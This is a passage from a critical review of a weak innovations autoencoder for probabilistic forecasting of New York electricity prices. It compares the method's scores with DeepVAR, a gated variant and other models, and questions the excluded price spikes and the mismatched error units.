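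It did much worse on some other data. For S&P 500 prices two days ahead, its absolute error was more than six times that of repeating an old price. Price levels are not stationary, so the theory does not apply to them. For road traffic eight hours ahead, its squared error was five times that of WaveNet, a convolutional network.

### Four seasons of New York prices

In the 2024 tests, Wang, Zhao and Tong used the stricter objective to forecast Long Island prices 60 minutes ahead. They retrained the networks every week on the previous 30 days of data, treating prices as approximately stationary over short periods. Among the competing methods, DeepVAR, a multivariate relative of DeepAR, was best at forecasting whole distributions. The errors below are the absolute errors of median forecasts divided by the mean absolute price. "Weak" stands for the weak innovations method.

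| Month | CRPS: weak | DeepVAR | Coverage of 90% intervals: weak | DeepVAR | Absolute error: weak | DeepVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 13.3 | 14.1 | 90.1% | 92.8% | 0.234 | 0.185 |
| October 2023 | 10.9 | 12.6 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 0.281 | 0.233 |
| January 2024 | 12.2 | 13.1 | 90.1% | 92.1% | 0.226 | 0.161 |
| April 2024 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 90.7% | 91.5% | 0.214 | 0.235 |

The CRPS was 6% to 13% lower than DeepVAR's in all four months, and the 90% intervals covered almost exactly 90% of outcomes. The 50% intervals were less accurate, with coverage between 46% and 54%. DeepVAR gave better median forecasts in three of the four months.

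These scores, like those for February 2023, exclude every price more than three standard deviations from the mean. No method predicted the spikes, one of which reached $6,752 per megawatt-hour in April 2024. If the rule removed 2% of prices and the intervals missed all of them, coverage across all prices would be about 88%. The excluded hours may matter more than all the others to a battery owner deciding when to sell.

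The method had much larger advantages in two smaller tests. In the first, it forecast the price difference between New York and the neighbouring PJM market 75 minutes ahead. It got the direction wrong 6% of the time, against 23% for the next best method, but the test period was only five days. In the second, it forecast PJM's area control error, a measure of imbalance on the grid, five minutes ahead. Its CRPS was 0.0081, against 1.25 for the runner-up, a transformer called BWGVT. These two scores are probably in different units, because a 150-fold difference is hard to reconcile with a median forecast only 23% more accurate and intervals about half as wide.

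### Later versions and pretrained competitors

In 2025, Tong and Wang proposed the autoencoder as the core of a "foundation model" for engineering data, one that users could adapt to many tasks. Their evidence came from the same four months of Long Island prices, and the scores were essentially the same. They did not train a model on one collection of series and test it on another.

In *Uncertainty-Gated Generative Modeling*, Gu and Zhang (2026) added a gate that makes the network rely less on uncertain inputs. The version they describe predicts a normal distribution and is trained mainly by likelihood, so it loses much of the original model-free design. They used data from 2018 to 2024 to forecast a New York series 24 hours ahead, and compared their method with 15 others. They call the series a price in some places and electricity load in others.

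| Method | Mean squared error | Normalized squared error | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated version | 0.128 | 0.0119 | 11 |
| 2024 weak innovations method | 0.351 | 0.0220 | 16 |
| GRU, a recurrent network | 0.412 | 0.0092 | 45 |
| PatchTST, a transformer | 1.751 | 0.0387 | 45 |

The gated version's mean squared error was 63.5% lower than the 2024 method's, but the raw errors are probably not comparable. If all the methods forecast the same data on the same scale, the ratio of raw to normalized error should be the same for each. It is about 45 for all the outside competitors and much lower for the two autoencoders. On the normalized measure, the GRU was the most accurate. Gu and Zhang do not report the coverage of any prediction intervals.

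None of these tests includes a current forecaster pretrained on large collections of other series. Wang, Zhao and Tong call three of their 2024 competitors "LLM-based", but these are transformers trained on the same price data. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, lists Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex among the models that can forecast a new series without further training. All three predict quantiles, so a tester could compare their CRPS and coverage directly with those of the weak innovations method, on records that keep the price spikes.
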